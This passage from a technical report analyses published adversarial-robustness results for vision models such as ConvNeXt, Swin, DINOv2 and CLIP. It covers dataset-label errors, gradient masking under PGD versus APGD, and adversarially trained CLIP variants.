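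Pretraining on ImageNet-21K is associated with much higher accuracy under natural distribution shifts. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports that ConvNeXt V1 Base is 62.3% accurate with this pretraining and 36.7% accurate without it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, accuracy rises from 38.2% to 51.6%. Clean accuracy rises by three points. The pretrained model also receives larger images, 384 pixels on a side instead of 224, so the improvement isn't entirely due to the data. These results on unusual photographs and drawings aren't evidence that a larger dataset helps against attacks optimized against the network.

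More pairs like this already exist, as Woo and colleagues list clean accuracies with and without ImageNet-21K for the Tiny, Base and Large sizes of both generations. A particularly useful comparison would be between the V1 Tiny with ImageNet-21K, which has 82.9% clean accuracy, and the V2 Tiny without it, which has 83.0%. They have the same number of parameters and nearly the same clean accuracy, so neither factor is likely to explain a difference in UA2. The V2 Tiny's UA2 is 9.8, so the comparison only requires running the eight attacks on the V1 Tiny.

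### The Huge model and a conflict over its score

The V2 Huge has 460 million more parameters than the Large without ImageNet-21K, and its clean accuracy is half a point higher at 86.3%, but its UA2 is 1.4 points lower. That UA2 is 1.8 points above the straight V1 line and 4.4 points below the V1 logit curve.

The published UA2 scores for the Huge model conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues give 19.1 instead of 17.7 in their discussion of progress in computer vision. The 17.7 is probably right, because it matches the average of the eight accuracies in the main table. The Large without ImageNet-21K also scores 19.1, which suggests a copying error. But an appendix says larger ConvNeXt-V2 models improve "across the board", with diminishing returns, which doesn't fit a Huge model that scores below the Large.

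This matters for the ImageNet-21K pair because the tables give scores on each of the eight attacks for the Huge's 17.7 but not for the Large's 19.1. If 19.1 belonged to the Huge and the Large's true score were lower, the larger dataset would have helped after all. A true score of 16, for example, would mean that ImageNet-21K added 3.2 points, close to the 3.8 that the straight line predicts. Re-evaluating this one model would remove the doubt.

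### Swin models with the wrong label

Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows from layer to layer. Kaufmann and colleagues' main results label Swin-base "IN-1K" and give it 85.3% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 15.2. The clean accuracy doesn't fit that label, which would otherwise make Swin-base a candidate for the baseline.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, report 83.5% accuracy for Swin-base trained on ImageNet-1K alone and 85.2% with ImageNet-21K pretraining, both with 224-pixel images. Larger images don't explain the difference, because without the extra data they raise accuracy only to 84.5%. Another table by Kaufmann and colleagues gives a UA2 of 16.2 for Swin-large, also labeled "ImageNet1K", but Liu and colleagues list Swin-large only with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The labels almost certainly refer to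 the dataset used for final fine-tuning, after both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

With the label corrected, Swin-base can be compared with the V2 Base, a network of the same size that was pretrained on masked ImageNet-1K images, with no extra images.

| Model | Parameters | Clean (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-base, presumably with ImageNet-21K | 88M | 85.3 | 15.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Base, ImageNet-1K only | 89M | 84.9 | 14.9 |

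The larger dataset brings no visible advantage at roughly equal clean accuracy. The architectures differ, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the ConvNeXt pair, but it doesn't depend on the Large's doubtful score. Swin-base lies close to the V1 trend, 1.9 points above the straight line and 0.4 below the logit curve. Anyone who trusted the label and added Swin-base to the baseline would be measuring the effect of ImageNet-21K against a model already pretrained on it.

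### Augmentation without extra data

Clean accuracy predicts UA2 much less well when the comparison includes other architectures and training methods. CutMix raises a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 6.1 and its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%. MoEx, which swaps feature statistics between training images, gives a UA2 of 6.0 and a clean accuracy of 79.1%. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives a UA2 of only 1.8, with a clean accuracy of 75.8%.

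The CutMix network has a higher UA2 than the V1 ConvNeXt Tiny, even though its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The V1 logit curve predicts a UA2 of 1.7 for the CutMix network and 2.0 for the MoEx network, and their actual scores are 4.4 and 4.0 points higher. No V2 model is that far above the curve. So a two- or three-point surplus for V2 is smaller than the difference that changing the augmentation can make without pretraining.

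By the published accuracies, 63% of the gain from CutMix comes from two attacks, Elastic and Wood. These two attacks also contribute most to the gain from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the V2 Large with ImageNet-21K. Modern training recipes routinely include CutMix, so part of the apparent progress from architecture or pretraining since ResNet-50 may come from augmentation.

The baseline for that progress is also uncertain. The main results give the ordinary ResNet-50 a UA2 of 1.6, which matches the average of its eight separate accuracies, but the table on augmentation gives 1.0. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested, on 1,000 images, whether attacks made for one network fool others. When they attacked each network directly in that experiment, the ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 13.2 and the V2 Tiny had 12.2.

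Sampling error with 1,000 images is too small to explain an increase from 1.6 to 13.2. The distortions were probably equally strong in both experiments, since the ResNet-50's accuracy on unoptimized distortions is 56.4% in the smaller one and 55.2% in a larger one. The increase most likely comes from a weaker search for distortions that fool the model. If so, the V2 Tiny's 8.2-point advantage over the ResNet-50 in the main results disappears when the attacks search less thoroughly. Comparisons between ConvNeXt models are more reliable if Kaufmann and colleagues used the same search settings for all of them.

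### Adversarial training at the same clean accuracy

Supervised models with adversarial training are much further from the trend. A ConvNeXt Base trained against L-infinity attacks has the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-50, 76.1%, but a UA2 of 22.3 instead of 1.6. (Kaufmann and colleagues give its training strength as 4/255 in one table and 8/255 in another, with identical scores.) The adversarially trained ViT-base has a UA2 of 25.8 and a clean accuracy of 76.8%. An ordinary ConvNeXt V1 Base has a UA2 of 9.7 and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, so adversarial training more than doubles its UA2 but lowers its clean accuracy by about eight points.

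Within a series of adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the relation between clean accuracy and UA2 reverses. As the strength of the L2 attacks used in training rises from 1 to 3 to 5, clean accuracy falls from 69.1% to 62.8% to 56.1% and UA2 rises from 6.4 to 12.2 to 13.9. The L-infinity series shows the same pattern, but its weakest setting has the same two scores as the weakest L2 setting, which may be a copying error.

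Adversarial training also protects against different attacks than the ones ordinary modern networks resist. The V2 Large with ImageNet-21K is more accurate than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt and ViT under five of the eight attacks: Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Gabor. The adversarially trained models have higher averages because of their accuracy under JPEG, Snow and Wood.

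## DINOv2 and the reliability of the attack search

DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest UA2 in Kaufmann and colleagues' main results, 27.7, even though it had no adversarial training. It is also the strongest apparent exception to the trend with clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-V2-large with ImageNet-21K is 1.2 points more accurate on clean images, but its UA2 is 8.5 points lower. ConvNeXt-V2-huge has almost the same clean accuracy as DINOv2 (86.3% and 86.1%), but its UA2 is 10 points lower. At 86.1% clean accuracy, the straight line through the ConvNeXt V1 models predicts a UA2 of 15.4 and the logit curve predicts 20.6 (both calculated here). DINOv2 is 12.3 points above the line and 7.1 above the curve, a larger surplus than any V2 model has on the same baselines.

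However, there is direct evidence that one of the attack searches missed a large number of errors on DINOv2.

### Pretraining and scores

DINOv2's developers trained a student network to match a teacher's output on 142 million curated images without labels. According to Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy's *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, only the largest DINOv2 network learned this way. The smaller ones, including ViT-large, learned to imitate it, a procedure called distillation. DINOv2 differs from the ConvNeXts in training objective and architecture as well as data, so even a genuine lead might not come from the size of its dataset.

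| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large, accuracy (%) | Lead over ConvNeXt-V2-large (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | +30.1 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | +14.3 |
| Snow | 14.2 | +10.2 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | +6.8 |
| Wood | 39.7 | +5.3 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | +3.5 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | +1.7 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | −3.7 |

Kaleidoscope accounts for 44% of the total lead, and JPEG and Snow together for another 36%. The JPEG result is the oddest, because no other model without adversarial training in the main results is more than 0.2% accurate under that attack.

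### The check with stronger attacks

DINOv2 also did surprisingly well under the ordinary L-infinity attack, which reduces the ConvNeXts and Swin-base to 0.0% accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore attacked it again with APGD-CE and APGD-T, counting an image as an error if either attack succeeded. Both belong to AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses and that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

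| L-infinity strength and search | ResNet-50, adversarially trained (%) | DINOv2 ViT-base (%) | DINOv2 ViT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, PGD | 46.8 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| 2/255, APGD-CE | 46.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2/255, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255, PGD | 38.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| 4/255, APGD-CE | 37.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4/255, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 33.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8/255, PGD | 23.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
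| 8/255, APGD-CE | 22.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 8/255, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(A shorter table in the same paper gives DINOv2 ViT-large 27.7% instead of 15.3% under PGD at 4/255, probably because its UA2 ended up in the wrong column.)

The stronger attacks lower the adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy by about five points at 4/255 and reduce DINOv2's to zero. On ImageNet-100, they also reverse the ranking of the two models. At 8/255, DINOv2 ViT-large has 37.7% accuracy under PGD and the ResNet-50 has 15.7%, but after both APGD attacks DINOv2 has 0.0% and the ResNet-50 has 13.6%.

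### How the stronger attacks search

Kaufmann and colleagues' L-infinity PGD takes 50 steps of a fixed size, 0.004 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. APGD ("Auto-PGD") takes 100 steps by default and starts with large ones. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. APGD-CE maximizes the same cross-entropy loss as PGD, so its improvement over PGD comes from how it searches the allowed region.

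APGD-T also changes the loss. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ (a logit) for each class and converts the scores to probabilities $p_i$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score of the correct class $y$ is $p_y - 1$, which approaches zero as the classifier becomes certain of that class. The L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter until it is so small that rounding errors can determine the sign or make the gradient exactly zero.

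APGD-T instead picks a wrong class $t$ and maximizes

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest score. It repeats the search for several likely wrong classes. Suppose the four largest scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the correct class has the 5, and $t$ has the 3. If there are no other classes, $p_y - 1$ is about −0.14. Multiplying every score by ten changes none of the classifier's answers, but $p_y - 1$ shrinks to about −0.000000002. The ratio in the formula is 2/4.5 before the multiplication and 20/45 after it, so APGD-T's loss stays the same.

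Changing the loss matters for many models. Croce and Hein compared their attacks with published robustness results in 49 cases. APGD found a lower accuracy than the published one in 21 cases with cross-entropy as its loss, and in 45 with an untargeted version of the ratio.

For DINOv2 ViT-large on ImageNet-1K at 4/255, APGD-CE accounts for nearly the whole drop in accuracy, lowering it from 15.3% to 0.8%. On ImageNet-100, APGD-CE lowers accuracy only from 39.7% to 17.3%, and APGD-T then lowers it to 0%. Using only APGD-CE, which changes just the step rule, would therefore have overstated DINOv2's robust accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 17 percentage points.

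### The flat curve

The PGD results already gave reason to doubt the attack search on DINOv2. As the limit grows from 2/255 to 8/255, DINOv2 ViT-large's accuracy falls by 2.3 points, from 16.7% to 15.3% to 14.4%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 22.9 points over the same range.

If the DINOv2 numbers were correct, about 69% of all images would change from right to wrong at some strength up to 2/255, about 2% between 2/255 and 8/255, and 14% only beyond 8/255. The gap in the middle is hard to explain as a property of the images, and much easier to explain if the search fails on about one image in seven, however large a change is allowed. The stronger attacks confirm this, since they find an error for practically every image at 2/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so ordinary PGD missed errors on practically all of the 14.4% of images still classified correctly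 at 8/255.

This is gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the typical case, in which the loss gradient is almost zero at an image that isn't robust, so PGD barely changes the image. Researchers usually look for masking in defenses. DINOv2 wasn't designed to resist attacks, so its masking is presumably a side effect of its training or of the classifier on top. Kaufmann and colleagues don't identify the cause.

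### What this means for the eight attacks

The ImageNet-UA attacks also follow gradients through DINOv2. If $x' = A(x,\delta)$ is the distorted image and $J$ holds the derivatives of its pixels with respect to the attack variables, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta L = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'} L.$$

When the pixel gradient on the right is zero, the gradient for the snowflakes or the wood grain is also zero, and when the pixel gradient is mostly noise, it does little to guide the search over $\delta$.

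The scores fit this explanation. DINOv2 has 14.2% under Snow, 14.3% under JPEG, 17.2% under Pixel and 17.7% under Glitch, all close to the 14% to 17% that the L-infinity search wrongly left standing. Suppose the search fails on the same 14.2% of images in all eight attacks, and a better search would find errors on all of them. DINOv2's UA2 would then be 13.5, which is lower than ConvNeXt-V2-large's and lower than both predictions from clean accuracy. (This scenario is calculated here from the published accuracies.)

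There are good reasons to doubt so large a correction. ConvNeXt-V2-large also has zero accuracy under the L-infinity attack, yet its UA2 is 19.2. The search evidently works on that network, so a model can have no L-infinity robustness and still withstand some of the other distortions. The eight attacks also take 80 to 100 steps instead of 50, and heavy distortion may make the classifier less certain, which would restore a useful gradient. Some of DINOv2's lead under Kaleidoscope may be real, because that attack covers parts of the image and DINOv2 was trained with some image patches hidden. Zimmerli and colleagues found DINOv2 resilient to geometric masks, which involve no gradient search.

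The JPEG score is the least reliable, since the JPEG attack is the most similar to the L-infinity attack and breaks every comparable network. Setting that score to zero lowers the UA2 only to 25.9. The rest of the UA2 comes from the other seven attacks, and the L-infinity check can't establish how much of it reflects real robustness.

### Self-supervised encoders in newer studies

In another study, even ordinary PGD removed nearly all of DINOv2's accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues attacked the ViT-base with 20 steps at a limit of 1 (presumably 1/255, though they give no unit) and left it with 0.75% accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues' PGD left a ViT-base with 12.0% at 2/255, even though a larger limit should make the attack stronger.

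*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2 ViT-small on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects. A 50-step PGD attack at 3/255 reduced the model's accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00%. The steps were about a quarter the size of those Kaufmann and colleagues used, which may have helped the attack succeed, but the network and the classifier also differed. The attack's failure on ImageNet therefore probably depends on details of the setup as well as on DINOv2's features.

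Belousov and colleagues also attacked image retrieval, where the system ranks images by the similarity of their features. Their attack pushed an image's features away from those of the original without using class scores, so an overconfident classifier could not interfere with it. Retrieval quality (mean average precision) fell from 84.46% to 0.46%, so the weakness is in the encoder.

The same study shows how a model can look robust when the attack no longer fits it. Blurring images attacked with PGD raised accuracy from 0.00% to 88.60%. The same blur restored accuracy to only 69.72% on images attacked with SIA, which is designed to survive such preprocessing.

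Çağatan and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison by amount of pretraining data. The original DINO and MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, used only ImageNet-1K for pretraining. The last column is the mean over 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image.

| Model | Pretraining images | Clean (%) | PGD, strength 0.25 (%) | PGD, strength 1 (%) | Mean of 18 attacks (%) |
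|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-base | 1.28 million | 77.99 | 57.88 | 8.58 | 42.58 |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 83.58 | 45.13 | 2.73 | 41.76 |
| DINOv2 ViT-base | over 140 million | 84.42 | 48.53 | 0.75 | 40.47 |

DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as much data and has the highest clean accuracy, yet it has the lowest accuracy under the stronger PGD attack and the lowest mean. The differences in the mean are small, and the comparison is confounded because MAE had some fine-tuning and DINOv2 ViT-base learned from a larger network. Masking could also have inflated the original DINO's 8.58%. Still, these results don't support the idea that DINOv2's large dataset made it robust to optimized pixel changes.

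The training method can affect robustness even without extra data. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The best self-supervised network, MoCoV3, averaged 40.5% accuracy over all attacks, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network, although MoCoV3's clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. But much of this average comes from weak attacks. Under PGD at a strength of 1, none of the eight networks was more than 1.5% accurate. The advantage also narrowed considerably when the researchers fine-tuned the networks on other datasets instead of training only a linear layer.

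Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, makes large gains over it on drawings and unusual photographs and has the best result on ordinary corruptions. None of these tests involves searching for inputs that cause errors, so they don't show how robust DINOv3 is to optimized attacks.

### A reliable test

APGD would be fairly easy to apply to ImageNet-UA. Each of the eight attacks limits $\delta$ by an L-infinity or L2 norm, just as pixel attacks limit the change to an image, so APGD's step rule can search $\delta$. A tester should run APGD separately with cross-entropy, APGD-T's loss and a loss on the encoder's features, and count an image as an error if any run succeeds.

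Each search also needs enough restarts and steps. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) doubled APGD's steps to 200 and used ten random restarts instead of one. Most defenses lost little additional accuracy, but SODEF lost about nine points. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), accuracy leveled off between 500 and 1,000 PGD steps. If DINOv2's accuracy under Kaleidoscope were still falling after 100 steps, the published 46.2% would be too high.

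Transferred attacks don't need DINOv2's gradients, because the tester computes the distortion on another network, such as a ConvNeXt, and then applies it to DINOv2. These attacks are usually weak. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, ViT-small had a UA2 of 57.3 against distortions computed for ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, but only 6.5 against distortions computed for ViT-small itself. A transferred attack that finds few errors therefore doesn't show that DINOv2 is robust. But if it fools DINOv2 on images where the direct search failed, it shows that the direct search missed errors.

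The same goes for gradient-free attacks, which try changes and keep those that help. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks where masking defeated even AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, while gradient-free ones could succeed. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a gradient-free attack found no errors that the gradient-based ones had missed, and accuracy fell steadily as the limit grew, as expected without masking.

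The accuracy curve should extend well beyond the benchmark's high strength. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) counts PGD accuracy above zero under unlimited distortion as a sign of masking. The images don't have to be recognizable at that point, because the purpose is to test the search. If DINOv2 kept 14% accuracy under the JPEG attack at ten times the usual strength, the search would clearly be at fault.

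Passing all these checks still wouldn't rule out masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that defenses can pass the usual tests and may still have this problem. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore decline to treat even 50-step PGD or AutoAttack as ground truth. They propose an attack-free score that measures how well a model's gradient lines up with the structure of the image. The score agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of model pairs, so it can serve as a warning but is too imprecise to measure a surplus of a few points.

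The ConvNeXts need to be tested with the same stronger search, because their scores set the baseline. If those scores hardly changed, DINOv2 would need a UA2 above 20.6 to stay above both V1 predictions.

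## CLIP-style models, with and without adversarial training

CLIP is considered robust because of how it performs under natural distribution shifts. Radford and colleagues found that its accuracy on shifted test sets was well above what its clean accuracy predicted, and that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on those test sets. CLIP does much worse when an attacker searches for inputs that it misclassifies.

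### The lead on natural shifts

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture on seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. The means over the natural shifts in this table were calculated for this report from the paper's results. ImageNet-C is the suite of 15 ordinary corruptions.

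| Architecture | Clean: standard / CLIP (%) | Seven natural shifts: standard / CLIP (%) | ImageNet-C: standard / CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 59.9 | 38.1 / 47.5 | 39.2 / 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 / 62.3 | 39.8 / 53.1 | 44.1 / 32.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 52.4 / 53.9 | 50.8 / 40.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 66.9 | 58.8 / 62.3 | 60.1 / 43.9 |

The CLIP ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the standard one on clean images but 9 points more accurate on the natural shifts. Part of this lead comes from ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Without that test set, the lead is 7 points.

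CLIP's lead is much smaller for the two vision transformers (ViTs). Wang, Jia and colleagues describe the standard models as trained on ImageNet-1K, but 84.2% is very high for a supervised ViT-B/16 trained without extra data. The standard ViT-B/16 was probably pretrained on ImageNet-21K. If so, the last row compares two kinds of large-scale pretraining.

CLIP's lead could come from the variety of its training images, since drawings, toys and cartoons are common on the web but scarce in ImageNet-1K. Its advantage is largest on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, where the standard ResNet-50 scores 35.1% and CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 60.5%. On ImageNetV2, the remake of ImageNet's test set, all four CLIP models are less accurate than their standard counterparts.

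Another possibility is that CLIP saw some of the test images, or near copies of them, during training. Wang, Jia and colleagues used a CLIP encoder to find test images very similar to ones in YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with OpenAI's unreleased training set. They removed those test images and tested again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set that replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings.

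This is weak evidence that overlap explains CLIP's lead. Images that closely resemble many web photographs may be easier to classify, so removing them could lower any model's accuracy. The drop also occurred on ImageNetV2, where CLIP had no lead in raw accuracy. Overlap could still contribute to the results on the other test sets, but it would have to be extensive to account for 25 points on ImageNet-R.

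### Corruptions and attacks

On ImageNet-C, all four CLIP models are 10 to 16 points less accurate than their standard counterparts. Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude that CLIP is less robust to synthetic shifts, but most of this gap also exists on clean images. The standard ResNet-50 loses 37.0 points from clean to corrupted images, and the CLIP ResNet-50 loses 33.2.

CLIP's predictions are also less stable. ImageNet-P contains image sequences in which a change such as blur or tilt gradually increases, and its score measures how often a model's prediction flips between frames. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The standard ResNet-50 scores 57.9 and the CLIP version scores 113.7.

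The FGSM, BIM and NES attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while BIM takes several, much like PGD without the random start. NES estimates the gradients from the model's outputs on randomly altered images. The typographic attack writes the name of a wrong class on the image in eight places, without optimizing against the model. It used all 50,000 validation images.

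| Model | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | BIM (%) | NES (%) | Typographic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.2 | 16.1 | 0.7 | 75.5 | 80.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 42.8 | 45.6 |

BIM leaves too little accuracy to show whether pretraining on captions helps.

The models do differ in accuracy under NES, but whether CLIP does worse than its clean accuracy predicts depends on the calculation. The CLIP ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy, less than the standard ResNet-50's 76%. But a straight line through the four standard models predicts 24% accuracy under NES for a model with the CLIP ResNet-50's clean accuracy, 6.5 points below its actual result. Both calculations are new to this report. The second can't settle the question because it extends the line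 16 points below the lowest clean accuracy among the standard models. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness to the common attacks as comparable to that of standard models, but its raw accuracy as much lower.

Under the typographic attack, the CLIP ResNet-50 has 22.6% accuracy, while the same kind of line predicts 47.8%. CLIP learned from images with captions that often repeat the words shown in the image, so it responds to written words as well as to objects. For a standard classifier, the words only cover part of the image. The attack changed the standard ResNet-50's prediction to the written class on 0.03% of images and the CLIP ResNet-50's on 40.4%. For the largest CLIP model in the study, a ResNet-50 scaled up 16 times, the figure was 50.2%.

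Some of the study's other attack results are harder to interpret, including those from DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The median change was 0.0002 for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.0020 for the standard ResNet-50 (presumably on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1). If images that a model already gets wrong count as needing no change, 40% of the changes for CLIP are zero, compared with 24% for the standard model. That would lower CLIP's median even if the two models were equally hard to fool on the images they get right.

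On CIFAR-10's small images, the standard ViT-B/16 kept 91.1% accuracy under BIM and 0.0% under DeepFool. BIM's search evidently failed on that model, so CIFAR-10 averages that include BIM understate how well CLIP compares.

A weak attack can also make CLIP look more robust than it is. In *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023), ordinary CLIP was more robust than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer, under a quick FGSM attack. When the attack continued, it eventually made CLIP predict the wrong class that the attack was targeting.

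Stronger searches confirm that ordinary CLIP is not robust to small pixel changes. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with two versions of APGD, the kind of search that exposed DINOv2's errors. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, the model's accuracy was zero on all 15 classification datasets. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) similarly reports robustness scores between 0.0 and 0.2 for both ordinary CLIP and ordinary DINOv2.

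CLIP might withstand some of the distortions in ImageNet-UA, as ConvNeXt-V2-large does. Kaufmann and colleagues show CLIP ViT-L/14's ImageNet-UA result only as a point in charts and don't print the score, so it can't be compared with the ConvNeXt trend to within a few points. That is too imprecise to support a conclusion about the model here.

### The training source sets the trend

If dataset size made CLIP robust, models trained on more of the same data should be more robust than those trained on less at the same clean accuracy. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) offers some evidence on this from tests of 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 ImageNet classifiers without image-text pretraining.

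Their test set, ImageNet-X, labels ImageNet's validation images by what makes each one unusual, such as an odd pose, a small object or an unexpected color. For each of ten such factors, the researchers plotted accuracy on the affected images against accuracy on the whole set, on probit axes.

CLIP models were more robust than other models of similar accuracy to changes in six factors (subcategory, smaller objects, larger objects, color, shape and texture). They were less robust to changes in pose and partial view, and followed the same trend as the other models on background. Even on ordinary photographs, then, CLIP is not consistently more robust than its accuracy predicts.

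The source of the training data also changed the trend. Models trained on the open LAION collections followed a different line from models trained on OpenAI's private dataset on every factor. LAION models did better on unusual shapes, while OpenAI's did better on backgrounds and poses. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same line, so a 25-fold increase in data from one source may have moved models along the trend but didn't raise them above it.

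This result would be expected if more data helped only by raising accuracy, while different data changed which images are hard for a model. However, Tu and colleagues used unmodified validation photographs for this comparison. Zimmerli and colleagues included CLIP models among the 36 vision models they tested on modified images, but they did not optimize the changes against each model. Neither study shows whether the LAION models would still fall on the same line under an attack optimized against each of them.

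Zero-shot CLIP relies more on an object's shape and less on its texture than standard models do. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this preference until the models resembled others pretrained on large datasets. So a robustness result for zero-shot CLIP may not hold for the same encoder after fine-tuning, even though its clean accuracy is higher.

### Adding attacks to CLIP's training

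Since ordinary CLIP has no L-infinity robustness at 4/255, several groups have added adversarial training. The approach that takes the least compute is to fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder briefly on attacked ImageNet-1K images. TeCoA uses the class labels to train the encoder so that each attacked image still matches the text description of its class.

FARE does without labels. It trains the encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the clean one:

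$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

If this succeeds, other systems built on CLIP's features can use the new encoder without retraining. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that FARE makes only two passes over the data in order to preserve what CLIP had learned.

Wang, Xie and colleagues instead put attacks into CLIP's pretraining from the beginning. Their ΔCLIP learned from DataComp-1B, a web collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs, in three stages:

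1. 5.12 billion training samples at 112 × 112 pixels, with two PGD steps per image and a limit of 4/255.
2. 512 million samples at 224 × 224 pixels, with three steps and the same limit.
3. 128 million samples at 336 × 336 pixels, with four steps and a limit of 8/255.

The attacker changes each image to make it match the wrong caption, and the image encoder learns to match it with the right one. The text encoder, trained beforehand on clean data, stays fixed. ΔCLIP trained on 5.76 billion attacked images, counting repeats, over 2,000 times as many images as in two passes over ImageNet-1K.

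The table compares these models. The small numbers after TeCoA and FARE are the training limits in color steps.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial training data | Clean (%) | L-infinity, 4/255 (%) | ImageNet-A, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400M pairs | none | 75.5 | 0.0* | 70.8 |
| TeCoA² ViT-L/14 | 400M pairs | 1.28M images | 80.1 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| FARE² ViT-L/14 | 400M pairs | 1.28M images | 74.5 | 17.4 | 40.6 |
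| TeCoA⁴ ViT-L/14 | 400M pairs | 1.28M images | 74.9 | 42.5 | 19.8 |
| FARE⁴ ViT-L/14 | 400M pairs | 1.28M images | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14 | none (image encoder) | 1.3B pairs | 74.8 | 60.0 | 46.1 |

(*Measured on the version that takes 336-pixel images, which has 76.6% clean accuracy.)

TeCoA⁴ and ΔCLIP have almost the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain their 17.5-point difference under attack. Both were also trained on web-scale data. However, ΔCLIP was trained on attacked versions of its web-scale images, and it also used a larger network, larger images and a stronger attack in the last stage.

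ΔCLIP's robustness carries over to most other datasets. On photographs of cars, it was 88.0% accurate under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE⁴. On satellite images, it was only 5.0% accurate, below FARE⁴'s 11.1%. But all these tests used the L-infinity attack at 4/255, so they measure robustness on unfamiliar images rather than robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

### Norms not used in training

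*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains its AdvXL models only against L-infinity attacks and also reports their robustness to attacks under other norms. The training datasets range from ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K to LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. The web images have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL trains on them with CLIP's objective of matching images to captions, keeping the text encoder fixed.

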